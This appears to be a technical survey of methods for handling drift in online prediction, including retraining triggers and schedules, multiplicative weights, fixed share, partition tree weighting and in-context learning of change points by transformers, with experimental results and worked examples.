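In simulations with 500 noisy observations, Baby and colleagues estimated the latest value of a signal at every step. On an oscillating signal with little noise, the mean squared error was 0.51 for Mazzetto and Upfal's adaptive-window method, 0.07 for Haar wavelets and 0.007 for a smoother wavelet. The adaptive-window method's error hardly changed when the noise increased fivefold, which suggests that nearly all of the error came from drift. Baby and colleagues used the constants from the theory, so the comparison partly reflects how loose those constants are.

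When the amount of noise was unknown, the wavelets lost their advantage on a signal that jumped between 0 and 1. At the highest noise level, the adaptive window had an error of 0.22, compared with about 0.3 for the two wavelet methods. The results were also mixed on 192 months of apartment sales in Dubai, where the methods estimated the current accuracy of several price models to choose between them. With 1% of the data available for this choice, Haar wavelets led to a mean squared error of 0.072, compared with 0.079 for a newer adaptive-window method. With 5%, the window method was slightly better, at 0.072 compared with 0.074.

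### Scheduled and triggered updates

Many systems do not learn between updates, so their operators must also decide when to update them. Operators can follow a fixed schedule or wait for a *trigger*, such as a rise in the error rate.

Miao, Yang and Cai (2026), in *AdaptLSTM*, compared these approaches on two Alibaba data-centre records, one for machines and one for containers (isolated packages of software that share machines). A neural network used the last 12 minutes of processor, memory, disk and network use to forecast the next few minutes. Miao and colleagues created drift artificially by rescaling the data, by a factor of 1.5 in the sudden case. Their trigger updated the network when its average error over the last 20 forecasts exceeded its average error on validation data from before deployment. The mean absolute errors over 301 steps were:

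| Record and drift | No updates | Every 8 steps | Triggered | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, gradual | 0.1699 | 0.1665 | 0.1678 | 0.1639 |
| Machines, sudden | 0.1776 | 0.1684 | 0.1674 | 0.1641 |
| Machines, recurring | 0.1737 | 0.1689 | 0.1691 | 0.1645 |
| Containers, gradual | 0.0329 | 0.0235 | 0.0159 | 0.0147 |
| Containers, sudden | 0.1289 | 0.0383 | 0.0261 | 0.0182 |
| Containers, recurring | 0.0964 | 0.0314 | 0.0150 | 0.0141 |

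The trigger clearly beat the eight-step schedule on containers, where the drift hurt performance far more. Part of its advantage under recurring drift came from updating more often, about 60 times versus 37. A five-step schedule, which also made 60 updates, had almost the same error as the trigger (0.0153).

On machines, the differences between the trigger and the schedule are too small to show which is better. Under gradual drift, Miao and colleagues also report an error of 0.1687 for a fixed schedule with 36 updates instead of 37. The two schedules are nearly identical, yet one had a lower error than the trigger and the other had a higher one.

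Miao and colleagues estimate that triggered updates use 20% of the resources needed to update at every step. This figure counts only the fifth of the machines that their method ranks as most important, but every update uses data from all of them. Under sudden drift, the trigger caused updates on about 14% of steps. In a timing test, it reduced update time by 45% and total running time by 25%. Update time fell by less than the number of updates did because each triggered update took more than four times as long as an update in the every-step method.

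Triggered updates also came late when the drift was gradual. Miao and colleagues examined 20 forecasts on which the triggered network did much worse than the one that updated at every step. The most common cause was a delay of 30 to 50 steps between the start of gradual drift and the first update. In one case of sudden drift, the first update came after two steps. Gradual drift initially raises the error by less than the error normally varies, so a trigger that reacts sooner would also react to noise more often.

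The trigger failed in a different way on the original container data, which had no artificial drift. It never fired, and the error stayed at 0.0312, while updating at every step reduced it to 0.0139. Miao and colleagues consider the lack of updates appropriate for stable data. But the result also shows that more training can improve a model even when its error rate is steady, and a trigger that waits for errors to rise can't detect this.

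Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found an advantage for fixed schedules when retraining was scarce. He limited a linear classifier to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings over 10,000 simulated examples, with drift starting halfway through. Each new model also took between 11 and 520 steps to train and deploy. The average accuracies after the drift began, in percent, were:

| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
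|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error above a threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| Statistical change alarm | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| No retraining | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The error threshold wasted most of its retrainings before the drift started. It fired when the average of the last 200 errors exceeded 27%, while the normal error rate was 23.8%. An average of 200 such errors has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance alone would often push it over the threshold. When new models took only 11 steps to deploy, the error threshold used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift and none after it. The statistical alarm retrained too rarely, using only 30% of its retrainings under gradual drift.

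Slow deployment helped the threshold policy. Under abrupt drift, its accuracy rose from 49% with the shortest delay to 72% with the longest, because it couldn't start a retraining while another was in progress and so still had retrainings left when the drift came. The same restriction hurt the most frequent schedule, which was due to retrain every 500 steps but had to skip every second retraining when the delay was 520 steps.

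Dasari's results depend heavily on the fixed limit, since each false alarm uses up one of the allowed retrainings. Miao and colleagues set no such limit, so their false alarms waste only computing time. Even with Dasari's limit, the threshold's 4-point lead under recurring drift was not statistically significant.

Some triggers reduce retraining without harming accuracy. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of computing-capacity forecasts, a drift alarm halved retrainings compared with a monthly schedule and improved forecasts for half the time series. On one machine, however, the monthly schedule was usually much more accurate. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) found at least one alarm for each of three datasets that saved training energy and preserved accuracy. But one alarm never fired on Alibaba data, and others fired so often on Google data that they used more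 energy than a fixed schedule. Operators therefore need to test a trigger on their own past data, and a maximum interval between retrainings would limit the damage if the trigger never fires.

The choice of retraining policy hardly mattered when Dasari's classifier also made a small update after every example. Accuracy on the simulated data was about 77% under all four policies, including no retraining, compared with 66% for the best policy without these updates. The classifier was a linear model that received each correct answer immediately. When answers arrive late, as with loan repayments, the small updates and any trigger based on errors are late too.

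## Switching between predictors online

A learner can run several predictors at once and shift weight between them as their results come in. The candidates might be a frozen model, a model trained on the last week and another trained on the last year, so nobody has to decide in advance how much history to use. The guarantees for this approach require no assumptions about probabilities and hold for every sequence of outcomes, including sequences with trends, dependence and abrupt changes. However, they only bound the learner's error relative to that of its own candidates.

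### Multiplicative weights

The basic method is *multiplicative weights*. The learner starts with equal weights on N predictors and repeats three steps:

1. Forecast the weighted average of the predictors' forecasts.
2. After seeing the outcome, multiply each predictor's weight by exp(−η × its loss).
3. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.

The *learning rate* η controls how strongly each result affects the weights. With log loss in natural units and η = 1, the factor in the second step is the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome, so the update is Bayes' rule. The regret against the best fixed predictor is then at most log₂ N bits, as for any average with equal starting weights. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* that no learner can guarantee less, because some predictor has a weight of at most 1/N at the first step,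 and it might be the only one that gave the outcome a probability above zero.

Other losses usually need a smaller learning rate. For losses between 0 and 1, Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, restates the standard bound over T steps:

regret ≤ ln N / η + ηT.

The first term is the loss added while the weights move away from equal, which takes longer at a low learning rate. The second is the loss added by reacting to noise. Setting η = √(ln N / T) balances them and gives a bound of 2√(T ln N). For two predictors, the bound is 53 over 1,000 steps, or 0.053 per step, and about 0.005 per step over 100,000 steps.

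Suppose the two predictors always forecast 0.9 and 0.1, and the learner uses Bayes' rule on the two-segment stream. Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 forecast by 9, and each 0 divides them by 9. The first half has 450 ones and 50 zeros, so at the change the odds are 9⁴⁰⁰ to 1, a number with 382 digits. A program that stores the weights as ordinary floating-point numbers would round the smaller weight to zero, and the 0.1 forecast could never recover. After the change, zeros outnumber ones by 0.8 per step on average, so the odds take 400/0.8 = 500 steps to return to even. In general, the learner needs about as many steps to stop favouring the first predictor as it spent in the first segment.

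The learner loses 1,737 bits in total, compared with 1,000 for a constant forecast of 0.5. Its regret against the best fixed predictor is still zero, because the 0.9 and 0.1 forecasts also lose 1,737 bits each. The guarantee that regret is at most 1 bit holds, but it doesn't keep the total loss low here.

### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, set a harder goal, which is to do almost as well as the best predictor in each segment when nobody knows the segments in advance. Their *fixed share* method adds one step to multiplicative weights. After each update, the learner takes a share α of every predictor's weight and divides it equally among the others. If w is a predictor's weight after the ordinary update, its new weight is

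(1 − α)w + α(1 − w)/(N − 1).

With two predictors and α = 0.01, this is 0.98w + 0.01, so no weight falls below 0.01. However long the first segment lasts, the odds against the 0.1 forecast never exceed 99 to 1. After the change, two zeros in a row bring the odds close to even, and a third puts the 0.1 forecast about 8 to 1 ahead. Since a tenth of the new symbols are ones, it takes about four steps to see three more zeros than ones and switch to the 0.1 forecast, compared with 500 steps for the Bayesian learner to switch.

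Reacting quickly has a cost when nothing has changed. Three zeros in a row also occur by chance in the first segment, about once every 1,000 symbols, and they mislead the learner for a few steps. For log loss, the regret against any sequence of predictors with m segments over T steps is at most

log₂ N + (m − 1) log₂((N − 1)/α) + (T − m) log₂(1/(1 − α)) bits.

The terms are the costs of finding the first predictor, making each switch, and staying put at all the other steps. On the stream with α = 0.01, they are 1, 6.6 and 14.5 bits, so the total loss is at most 491 bits. The choice of α involves a trade-off:

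| Share α | Net contrary symbols before the 0.1 forecast leads | Bound on regret against the known source (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 79 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 22 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 5 | 14 |

The second column gives the number of contrary symbols needed when the weight starts at its lowest possible value. This number grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so even a tiny share α makes a large difference compared with none.

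Fixed share is a form of Bayesian averaging. The candidates are all possible sequences of predictors, and the prior gives each sequence the probability it would have if the best predictor changed with probability α at every step. With a small α, this prior puts far more weight on sequences with few switches than a uniform prior would. The learner only has to store one number per predictor.

The method also handles recurring sources, which adaptive windows handle badly. If the stream alternates between two sources every 500 symbols, each new segment adds at most 14 bits of loss with α = 0.01, or 0.03 bits per symbol. The learner does not need to relearn anything, because both forecasts are still on its list.

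A constant share is a poor choice if the source may stay the same for a very long time. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) observes that the regret bound appears to grow linearly with time unless the switching rate suits the data. With α = 0.01 and no changes in the source, the bound is about 14,500 bits over a million steps. In *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, Bousquet shows how to tune α automatically. This adds the same loss as learning the bias of a coin, about 6 bits over 1,000 steps, but memory use grows with the length of the sequence.

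A simpler option is to reduce the share over time. Adamskiy and colleagues studied a scheme that starts a fresh copy of the Bayesian learner at every step and averages over all the copies. They proved that it makes the same forecasts as fixed share with α = (N − 1)/(Nt) at step t. With two predictors the share is 1/(2t), and their formula gives a regret of at most 16 bits on the two-segment stream. The scheme does not require the stream's length or the number of changes in advance. The learner gradually becomes slightly slower to react, needing seven net contrary symbols after a million steps without a change, compared with about four at step 500.

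All these guarantees are relative to the predictors on the list. If the probability of a one moved to 0.5, the 0.9 and 0.1 forecasts would each lose an average of 1.74 bits per symbol, and a learner could satisfy the bound while doing almost as badly. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) extends the original algorithm, which handles only finitely many predictors, to infinite families.

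### Averaging over segmentations

Veness and colleagues' *Partition tree weighting* learns new forecasts after each change instead of choosing from a list. It applies any predictor designed for an unchanging source, such as the KT estimator, separately to each segment of the data. Since the segment boundaries are unknown, it averages over many ways of dividing the sequence.

The method considers only divisions that come from repeated halving. If K(x) is the probability that the KT estimator gives to a stretch of data x, then for a stretch of up to 2ᵈ symbols

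PTW_d(x) = ½ K(x) + ½ PTW_{d−1}(first half) × PTW_{d−1}(second half),

where the first half contains the first 2ᵈ⁻¹ symbols. The first term covers the possibility that the stretch is a single segment. The second covers a change at the midpoint, after which each half may be divided in the same way. At a single symbol the recursion stops, and PTW₀ is just K.

The number of divisions grows from 5 for four symbols to 26 for eight and 458,330 for 32. But they share most of their parts, so the recursion can average over all of them using about log₂ n operations per symbol and storing about log₂ n numbers. Genewein and colleagues compared the recursion with an exact average over every possible segmentation, which takes time proportional to n².

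When the divisions are restricted, the number of extra bits a change requires depends on where it happens. For 1,000 symbols, the first midpoint is at 512. A change exactly there would take 3 bits to encode, and learning the two biases would add about 10. The change at 500 needs eight successive splits, which leave nine segments instead of two. Encoding this division takes 17 bits, and learning a bias in each segment adds roughly 26. The alternative is to treat the change as if it came at 512, with about 30 bits of extra loss from the 12 misplaced symbols. Either way, the regret against the known source is at most about 43 bits. The best possible regret is around 20 bits, and the KT estimator alone has a regret of 536 bits.

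If the learner knows the two forecasts in advance, it can use their equal-weight average as the base predictor instead. The same calculation gives at most 26 bits, slightly more than fixed share with α = 0.01, but there is no rate to choose. Veness and colleagues argue that their prior is better at avoiding clusters of change points but takes more time and memory. Their worst-case bound for the KT version grows with the number of segments times (log n)², while the best methods add only log n per segment.

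In simulations by Veness and colleagues, partition tree weighting had the lowest regret of the methods tested when the stream had few segments. With many segments, György and colleagues' method had slightly lower regret but took several times as long to run. Veness and colleagues also replaced the KT estimator in a file compressor with partition tree weighting. The modified compressor did at least as well as the original on all 18 test files, but the gain depended on the type of file. The compressed size of one non-text file fell from 2.39 to 2.25 bits per byte, while the English text files improved by roughly 1% or less.

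### Total variation and partial feedback

Counting segments suits abrupt changes. For gradual drift, theorists often use the *total variation*, which adds up how far the expected losses move:

Δ = Σₜ maxₐ |ℓₜ₊₁(a) − ℓₜ(a)|, summed over t from 1 to T − 1,

where ℓₜ(a) is the expected loss of action a at step t. Path length, by contrast, measures how far the comparator moves.

Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, use total variation for *bandit* problems, in which the learner sees only the outcome of the action it chose. A news site that picks one headline for its front page, for example, never finds out how many clicks another would have received. For J − 1 changes with total variation Δ, they give the optimal dynamic regret, which they credit to earlier work by Besbes and colleagues, as of order

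min{ √(JT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T },

ignoring logarithms and the number of actions.

The T^(2/3) rate comes from a trade-off like the one for windows. Suppose the learner divides the T steps into blocks of b steps and starts again in each block. Finding a good action from scratch adds about √b to the regret per block, or T/√b in total. Within a block, the best single action can do worse than the best action at each step because the losses change, which adds at most about bΔ in total. The sum is smallest when b is about (T/Δ)^(2/3), where it is of order Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3). The average regret per step is then of order (Δ/T)^(1/3), the same cube root of the drift rate as in the error bound for windows.

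Over a million steps, a slow slide with Δ = 1 gives a block length of 10,000 and a regret of about 10,000, or 0.01 per step. A single jump of the same size gives a regret of about √(2 × 1,000,000) ≈ 1,400, because the learner restarts only once.

Seeing every action's outcome reduces the penalty for having many actions, but this block argument still gives a T^(2/3) rate. With partial feedback, the learner may also miss an improvement in an action it has abandoned, so it has to keep trying actions that looked bad in the past. Chen and colleagues note that many methods also require the number or extent of the changes in advance. They prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can imitate an algorithm that achieves the optimal rate.

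### When slower learning appears to win

The choice of comparator can reverse a comparison between learning rates. Wang ran multiplicative weights on five predictors whose quality changed over time and measured regret against the best fixed weighting in hindsight. In the sudden case the predictors' quality flipped halfway through, in the gradual case it changed linearly, and in the recurring case it oscillated. With η* = √(ln N / T), which is 0.04 here, the total regrets over 1,000 steps were:

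| Drift | η*/2 | η* | 2η* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.7 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Gradual | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Recurring | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The slowest rate had the lowest regret in every case, and Wang recommends it when the pattern of drift is unknown. But these figures do not show that slow adaptation gives better forecasts than methods designed for change. The two-segment stream demonstrates why. The best fixed weighting of the 0.9 and 0.1 forecasts is an equal one, which forecasts 0.5 and loses 1,000 bits. With the ones spread evenly through each half, the results are:

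| Learner | Loss (bits) | Regret against best fixed weighting | Regret against known source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights throughout (η = 0) | 1,000 | 0 | 531 |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 0.001 | 1,029 | 29 | 560 |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 0.01 | 1,540 | 540 | 1,071 |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 1 | 1,737 | 737 | 1,268 |
| Fixed share, α = 0.01 | at most 491 | at most −509 | at most 22 |

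Among the multiplicative-weights learners, the one that never updates its weights performs best. A higher learning rate does not help them adapt, because their weights depend on total losses since the start. Whatever the value of η, the odds return to even only at step 1,000. A higher rate only makes the learner more confident in the first segment's forecast, which increases its error in the second. Wang's algorithm scores each predictor by how much it improves the combined forecast, but its weights also accumulate evidence from every earlier step. The experiment therefore compares learners that differ in how strongly they respond to accumulated evidence, and none of them discounts older evidence.

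Regret measures how much more a learner loses than its comparator, so it does not show how much the comparator itself loses. The learner with zero regret in the third column loses more than twice as much as fixed share. Recurring drift looks easiest in Wang's table for a similar reason. The oscillation averages out, so a fixed weighting is competitive, and a learner that stays near it has little regret whether or not its forecasts are good at any particular time.

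In a separate experiment, Wang measured the rate of missed detections, which does not depend on a fixed comparator. Compared with fixed weights, recomputing the weights from a sliding window of the last 50 results reduced the miss rate from 15.2% to 11.9% under sudden drift and from 16.0% to 12.7% under recurring drift. Under gradual drift, fixed weights had a slightly lower miss rate, 5.9% compared with 6.1%.

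Wang also states that regret divided by √T falls as T grows in all the drift scenarios, but under sudden drift at the highest rate it rose from 0.058 at 100 steps to 0.159 at 1,000. The experiment therefore does not confirm the claimed trend, though the results are consistent with the theoretical bound, which is about 2.5 on the same scale.

### Totals and single steps

A regret bound limits only the total regret, so most of that regret can come from a few steps. On the two-segment stream, fixed share with α = 0.01 has an average regret of at most 0.022 bits per symbol, but its expected loss at the first step after the change is about 2.9 bits, almost as high as that of a learner that never adapts.

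The loss can be even more concentrated when predictors make forecasts closer to 0 or 1. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) notes that a single poor prediction can cause a very large log loss. If the two forecasts were 0.999 and 0.001, fixed share would lose about 6.5 bits on the first zero after a long run of ones, though the bound on total regret would still be 22 bits. Such a loss may not matter in data compression, where only the final file size counts, but one badly wrong forecast of a patient's reaction to a drug could do harm that later accuracy can't undo.

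Adamskiy and colleagues give a more informative guarantee by bounding the regret of fixed share on every interval. With α = 0.01, the regret over any ten consecutive steps is at most 6.8 bits. This rules out a long period of poor forecasts after a change, but still allows about 30 times the average regret per step. They also prove that fixed share is optimal in this respect, since for any other algorithm, some version of fixed share has worst-case regret that is no higher.

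The bounds also do not account for how different predictions would have changed the outcomes. They hold even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the learner's weights, but every predictor is scored on the outcomes that actually occurred. Suppose a navigation app combines one predictor that always predicts a clear road with another that always predicts a jam. If the app follows the first, it sends drivers to the road and causes a jam. The second predictor is then scored as correct, although the road would have stayed clear if the app had followed it. Low regret here means that the app did nearly as well as the best predictor on the traffic it helped create. It does not show whether a different policy would have produced better traffic.

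## Adapting from context with fixed weights

Fixed share and partition tree weighting adapt through update rules that people designed. A neural network with fixed weights can also adapt to a new source, because its forecasts depend on its *context*, the part of the sequence it has read so far. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. For example, a language model that has read three invoices in an unfamiliar format may fill in a fourth correctly. It loses this ability in a new conversation without the examples.

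During training, a network learns how to use its context, so it also learns assumptions about how sources behave. It can become very good at handling the kind of change its training sources went through. If those sources never changed, it may keep relying on old evidence long after that evidence stops being relevant.

### How fixed weights can learn

The KT estimator is a simple example of learning with a fixed formula. Its forecasts change because the counts of zeros and ones that go into the formula change. In a neural network, the weights correspond to the formula, and the numbers the network computes from its context correspond to the counts.

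Genewein and colleagues prove that a model with no memory of earlier symbols generally can't match a Bayesian predictor, however many parameters it has. For example, if a sequence may come from a coin with bias 0.2 or one with bias 0.8, the best forecast depends on the tosses so far, so no fixed list of forecasts suits both coins.

Transformers use their context through an operation called *attention*. At each position, the network gives every earlier position a score. It exponentiates the scores, rescales them to sum to 1, and uses the results as weights to average the information stored at those positions.

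This operation is close to what multiplicative weights requires, as Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, show with an explicit construction:

1. The network carries a list of numbers from each round to the next, containing the logarithm of every predictor's weight.
2. It uses these logarithms as attention scores. Exponentiating them recovers the weights, so attention outputs the weighted average of the predictors' forecasts.
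3. After seeing the outcome, the network adds a constant η to the logarithm for each predictor that was right, which multiplies that predictor's weight by exp(η).

A two-layer network with weights set by hand reproduced the algorithm's forecasts to 11 decimal places over 500 rounds. This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

### Why log loss favours informed Bayes

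Suppose developers train a network by repeatedly picking a source at random from some family, generating a sequence from it, and adjusting the network's weights to reduce its log loss on that sequence. They never give the network a label identifying the source.

If the family consists of two equally likely coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, then 80% of the sequences that start with a one come from the 0.8 coin. The next symbol in these sequences is a one with probability

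0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

A network that minimises its log loss should therefore forecast 0.68 after a single one and 0.76 after two ones in a row. Informed Bayes, the predictor that has the family and the prior but must infer the source, should make the same forecasts. The network can learn these numbers just by matching how often a one follows each beginning in its training data.

The same reasoning works for any family. Among all the training sequences that begin with the same symbols, the next symbol has exactly the probabilities that informed Bayes gives it. If Q is the network's forecast and B is that of informed Bayes, then

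expected loss of Q = expected loss of B + expected D(B‖Q),

where D(B‖Q) is the excess loss from forecasting Q when the true probabilities are B. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two forecasts are identical. Reducing the log loss therefore pushes the network towards informed Bayes, even if its developers have never heard of Bayes' rule.

Genewein and colleagues list two conditions for a network to match informed Bayes. Some setting of its weights must reproduce informed Bayes, and training must find that setting. Feder and Urbanke found that both conditions roughly hold for simple sources. They trained one transformer only on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins of all biases. Over 256 tosses of a 0.2 or 0.8 coin, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower. A Bayesian predictor saves almost exactly the same amount, 2.29 bits, by knowing that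 the bias is one of those two values.

Harder sources need larger networks. In one family of sources, each of 16 symbols encoded a pair of letters that evolved independently, and the encoding changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers had a regret of about 0.14 bits per symbol relative to the known source, slightly worse than the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040 bits, close to the 0.038 bits of the informed Bayesian predictor.

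Networks also learn which parts of the context are relevant. When a symbol appears for the first time, the context contains no example of what follows it. In one of Feder and Urbanke's families, some symbols were common after every other symbol, so the rest of the sequence was still useful evidence. Transformers trained on this family used that evidence, and after 64 symbols in one setting, their forecasts following a new symbol were 0.79 bits better than a uniform guess. In another family, what followed one symbol gave no information about what tended to follow another. A transformer trained on that family correctly guessed almost uniformly after a new symbol, though doing so would have been a mistake in the first family.

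The formula averages over the training sequences, which is a limitation when the source changes. A type of sequence that almost never occurs in training contributes almost nothing to the loss, so training does little to correct the network's forecasts on such sequences.

### Networks trained on change points

In 2023, Genewein and colleagues tested whether networks could learn to handle change points from examples alone. Each sequence was a piecewise stationary stream of 256 bits, with a different bias in each segment. They trained transformers and several kinds of *recurrent* network, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. They used four patterns of change:

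- segments of equal length
- segments of random length, with every length from 1 to 256 equally likely
- the repeated halving that partition tree weighting assumes
- the pattern assumed by a Bayesian method that averages over every possible segmentation

Each type of network was trained from ten random starting points and tested on 10,000 new sequences. When the test sequences followed the training pattern, the best run of nearly every type came close to the lowest achievable regret. The simplest recurrent network did slightly worse on the halving pattern. On the last pattern, every run of every type matched the exact Bayesian method almost perfectly. The networks had learned to discount old evidence after a change without being told where the changes occurred.

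With equal segments, the networks learned the timetable and did as well as a KT estimator reset at every change point. But a network that has learned a timetable would presumably follow it even when it no longer applies. Suppose a network was trained on changes every 20 symbols and then tested on a coin whose bias never changed. If it discarded its evidence on schedule, relearning the bias would add about 2 bits to its loss every 20 symbols. Over 1,000 symbols, that would add roughly 100 bits, compared with about 5 for an ordinary KT estimator.

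Genewein and colleagues did not run that test, but they tried other mismatches. Networks trained on the halving pattern were no longer optimal when segment lengths were random, though they performed slightly better than partition tree weighting. The networks that had imitated partition tree weighting most closely on the halving pattern tended to be the least robust to random lengths, so a low loss on the training pattern was a poor guide to performance on a different one.

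Performance also worsened with length when Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. Regret relative to partition tree weighting grew as the sequences got longer. *LSTMs*, recurrent networks designed to retain information for longer, worsened least. Some of this decline comes from the change pattern rather than length itself. Under repeated halving, a change is most likely at the midpoint, which is symbol 128 in a sequence of 256 but symbol 2,048 in a sequence of 4,096. A network trained on short sequences has therefore learned change positions that are wrong for longer ones.

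### One change point and four levels of information

Dudley and colleagues studied how much it helps to tell a network about a coming change. Each sequence contained 30 pairs of an input and a noisy answer, with one switch between linear rules. During training, the switch was equally likely to come after any pair from the 10th to the 20th. In the test, it always came after the 12th pair, so a network could not do well simply by assuming a switch in the middle. The errors are averages over 5,000 test sequences.

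They trained four versions of a transformer with different information:

| Information about the change | First forecast under the new rule | Later forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position, from the start | about as good as a forecast with no data | improve as new pairs arrive |
| Exact position, once it has happened | much worse, because it relies on the old rule | match the first version from the next pair on |
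| Range of possible positions | much worse | take several pairs to recover |
| None | much worse | take several pairs to recover |

The versions told the exact position of the change in advance also made better forecasts before it happened. The other versions hedged because the new rule could begin at any pair from pair 11 onwards, and this made their forecasts worse while the old rule still applied.

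The last two rows are so similar because, as Dudley and colleagues point out, every training sequence changed within the same range, and the version given no information could learn that range from the data. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a transformer would detect a change that could come at any time or not at all.

The benchmark for these two versions is a Bayesian predictor that considers every possible change point. Its forecast is

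Σₖ αₖ mₖ,

where mₖ is the forecast if the change came after pair k, and αₖ is the probability of that change point given the data. The version with the known range followed this benchmark closely. But the benchmark would fail on a sequence whose rule never changed. After 20 pairs with no sign of a change, the only possibility left is that the change comes right after pair 20. The predictor would therefore discard a perfectly good rule at pair 21 and relearn it from scratch. A network that imitates the benchmark well should make the same mistake.

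Dudley and colleagues also proved that a transformer can approximate this predictor as closely as desired. Their construction relies on running totals. On the two-segment stream, for example, there are 450 ones in the first 500 symbols and about 455 in the first 550. Subtracting one total from the other gives 5 ones in the last 50 symbols, which is all a KT estimator needs to start afresh at the change. The transformer does the following for linear rules:

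1. It computes running totals of the products needed to fit a linear rule.
2. For each possible change point, it subtracts the total at that point from the current total.
3. It fits a rule to each resulting segment and calculates how well that change point explains the data.
4. It averages the forecasts, giving more weight to change points that explain the data better.

The construction uses one attention unit for each possible change point. It needs 11 units for the range of change points in the experiment, but only one if the change point is known. If the change can occur anywhere in the sequence, the number of units grows with the sequence's length.

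The proof covers a single change between linear rules, and it shows that suitable weights exist without showing that training finds them. Chen and colleagues' result for changing bandit problems also proves that suitable weights exist. Its regret guarantee applies to a trained network only to the extent that the network imitates the algorithm accurately, and a network trained on other kinds of change might not imitate it accurately.

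Assumptions from training can also help. In another version of the regression task, the new rule was roughly the old one with its sign reversed, so the best strategy was to keep the old evidence and reverse its sign. A transformer given the position of the change learned to do this and nearly matched a method that used the relationship explicitly. The main results also held for sequences of 40 states from a dynamical system, in which each state depended on the one before.

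Finally, Dudley and colleagues gave an existing tabular foundation model information about the timing of changes, without retraining it. They used disease records from Thailand between 1980 and 2021, in 30-step windows around policy changes. Adding a column with the time to or from the policy change reduced the average error of three-step forecasts made shortly before the change by about 25%. The advantage faded as data from the new period accumulated. Adding the distance to the nearest US central bank announcement also reduced the average error of next-day forecasts for an interest rate and a stock index. These experiments show that a pretrained model can use the date of a change if someone supplies it, but not that it can find the date itself.

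### Networks that never saw a change

Feder and Urbanke tested the opposite case, in which no source in the training data ever changed. They reused their 64-symbol family of letter pairs, this time without scrambling the symbols. Each letter had its own *transition matrix*, a table with the probabilities of the next letter given the current one. The matrices stayed the same throughout every training sequence, but in the test, Feder and Urbanke replaced one or both after 256 symbols without any signal. They compared a two-layer transformer with informed Bayes for the training family, which also assumes that the matrices never change.

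Both predictors still had a much higher regret after 1,024 symbols, by which time three quarters of the context came from the new source. In one of the two settings tested, the figures in bits per symbol were:

| Change after 256 symbols | Transformer | Informed Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.066 | 0.062 |
| One new matrix | 0.239 | 0.236 |
| Two new matrices | 0.416 | 0.417 |

Almost all of the extra regret comes from the symbols produced by the old source. A predictor that discarded those first 256 symbols would have 768 from the new source. If regret is inversely proportional to the amount of relevant data, as it roughly is for simple sources, its regret would be about 0.08 bits. Informed Bayes has about five times that regret because it mixes the old transitions with the new ones. The transformer had all the symbols in order and could in principle have ignored the old ones, but its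 training had never rewarded doing so.

Feder and Urbanke also predicted that two new matrices would add twice as much regret as one, because the letters evolve independently and their log losses add up. One new matrix added 0.173 bits to the transformer's regret, and two added 0.350, close to the 0.345 that doubling the unrounded figure gives. This shows that the transformer kept treating the letters separately. For informed Bayes, two new matrices added 0.355 bits. The doubling isn't evidence that the transformer adapts as fast as informed Bayes, because any predictor that handled the two letters separately and in the same way would show it too. The table is better evidence for that, since the two predictors have similar regrets in every row.

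An experiment with coins shows how the training family determines the speed of adaptation. Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1. The test sequences started with a bias of 0.2 and changed to 0.8 after 64 or 128 tosses. The regrets after 256 tosses, in bits per toss, were:

| Biases in training | Change after | Transformer | Informed Bayes |
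|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 64 tosses | 0.001 | less than 0.001 |
| Any | 64 tosses | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 128 tosses | 0.598 | 0.569 |
| Any | 128 tosses | 0.276 | 0.280 |

With only two possible biases, informed Bayes behaves like the Bayesian learner that chose between forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1. After the coin changes, it needs about as many tosses to stop favouring the first coin as it saw from that coin. If the change comes after 128 tosses, informed Bayes is about equally likely to favour either coin at toss 256, usually with great confidence. Favouring the wrong one gives a regret of 1.2 bits per toss, so the average regret is close to 0.6 bits. If the change comes after 64 tosses, informed Bayes strongly favours the new coin by toss 256 and the regret is almost zero.

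A predictor that allows any bias instead forecasts roughly the share of ones so far. This share is 0.5 at toss 256 if the change came halfway, and 0.65 if it came after 64 tosses. The errors are less extreme but take longer to disappear. The better training family therefore depends on when the change comes and when the user needs the forecast.

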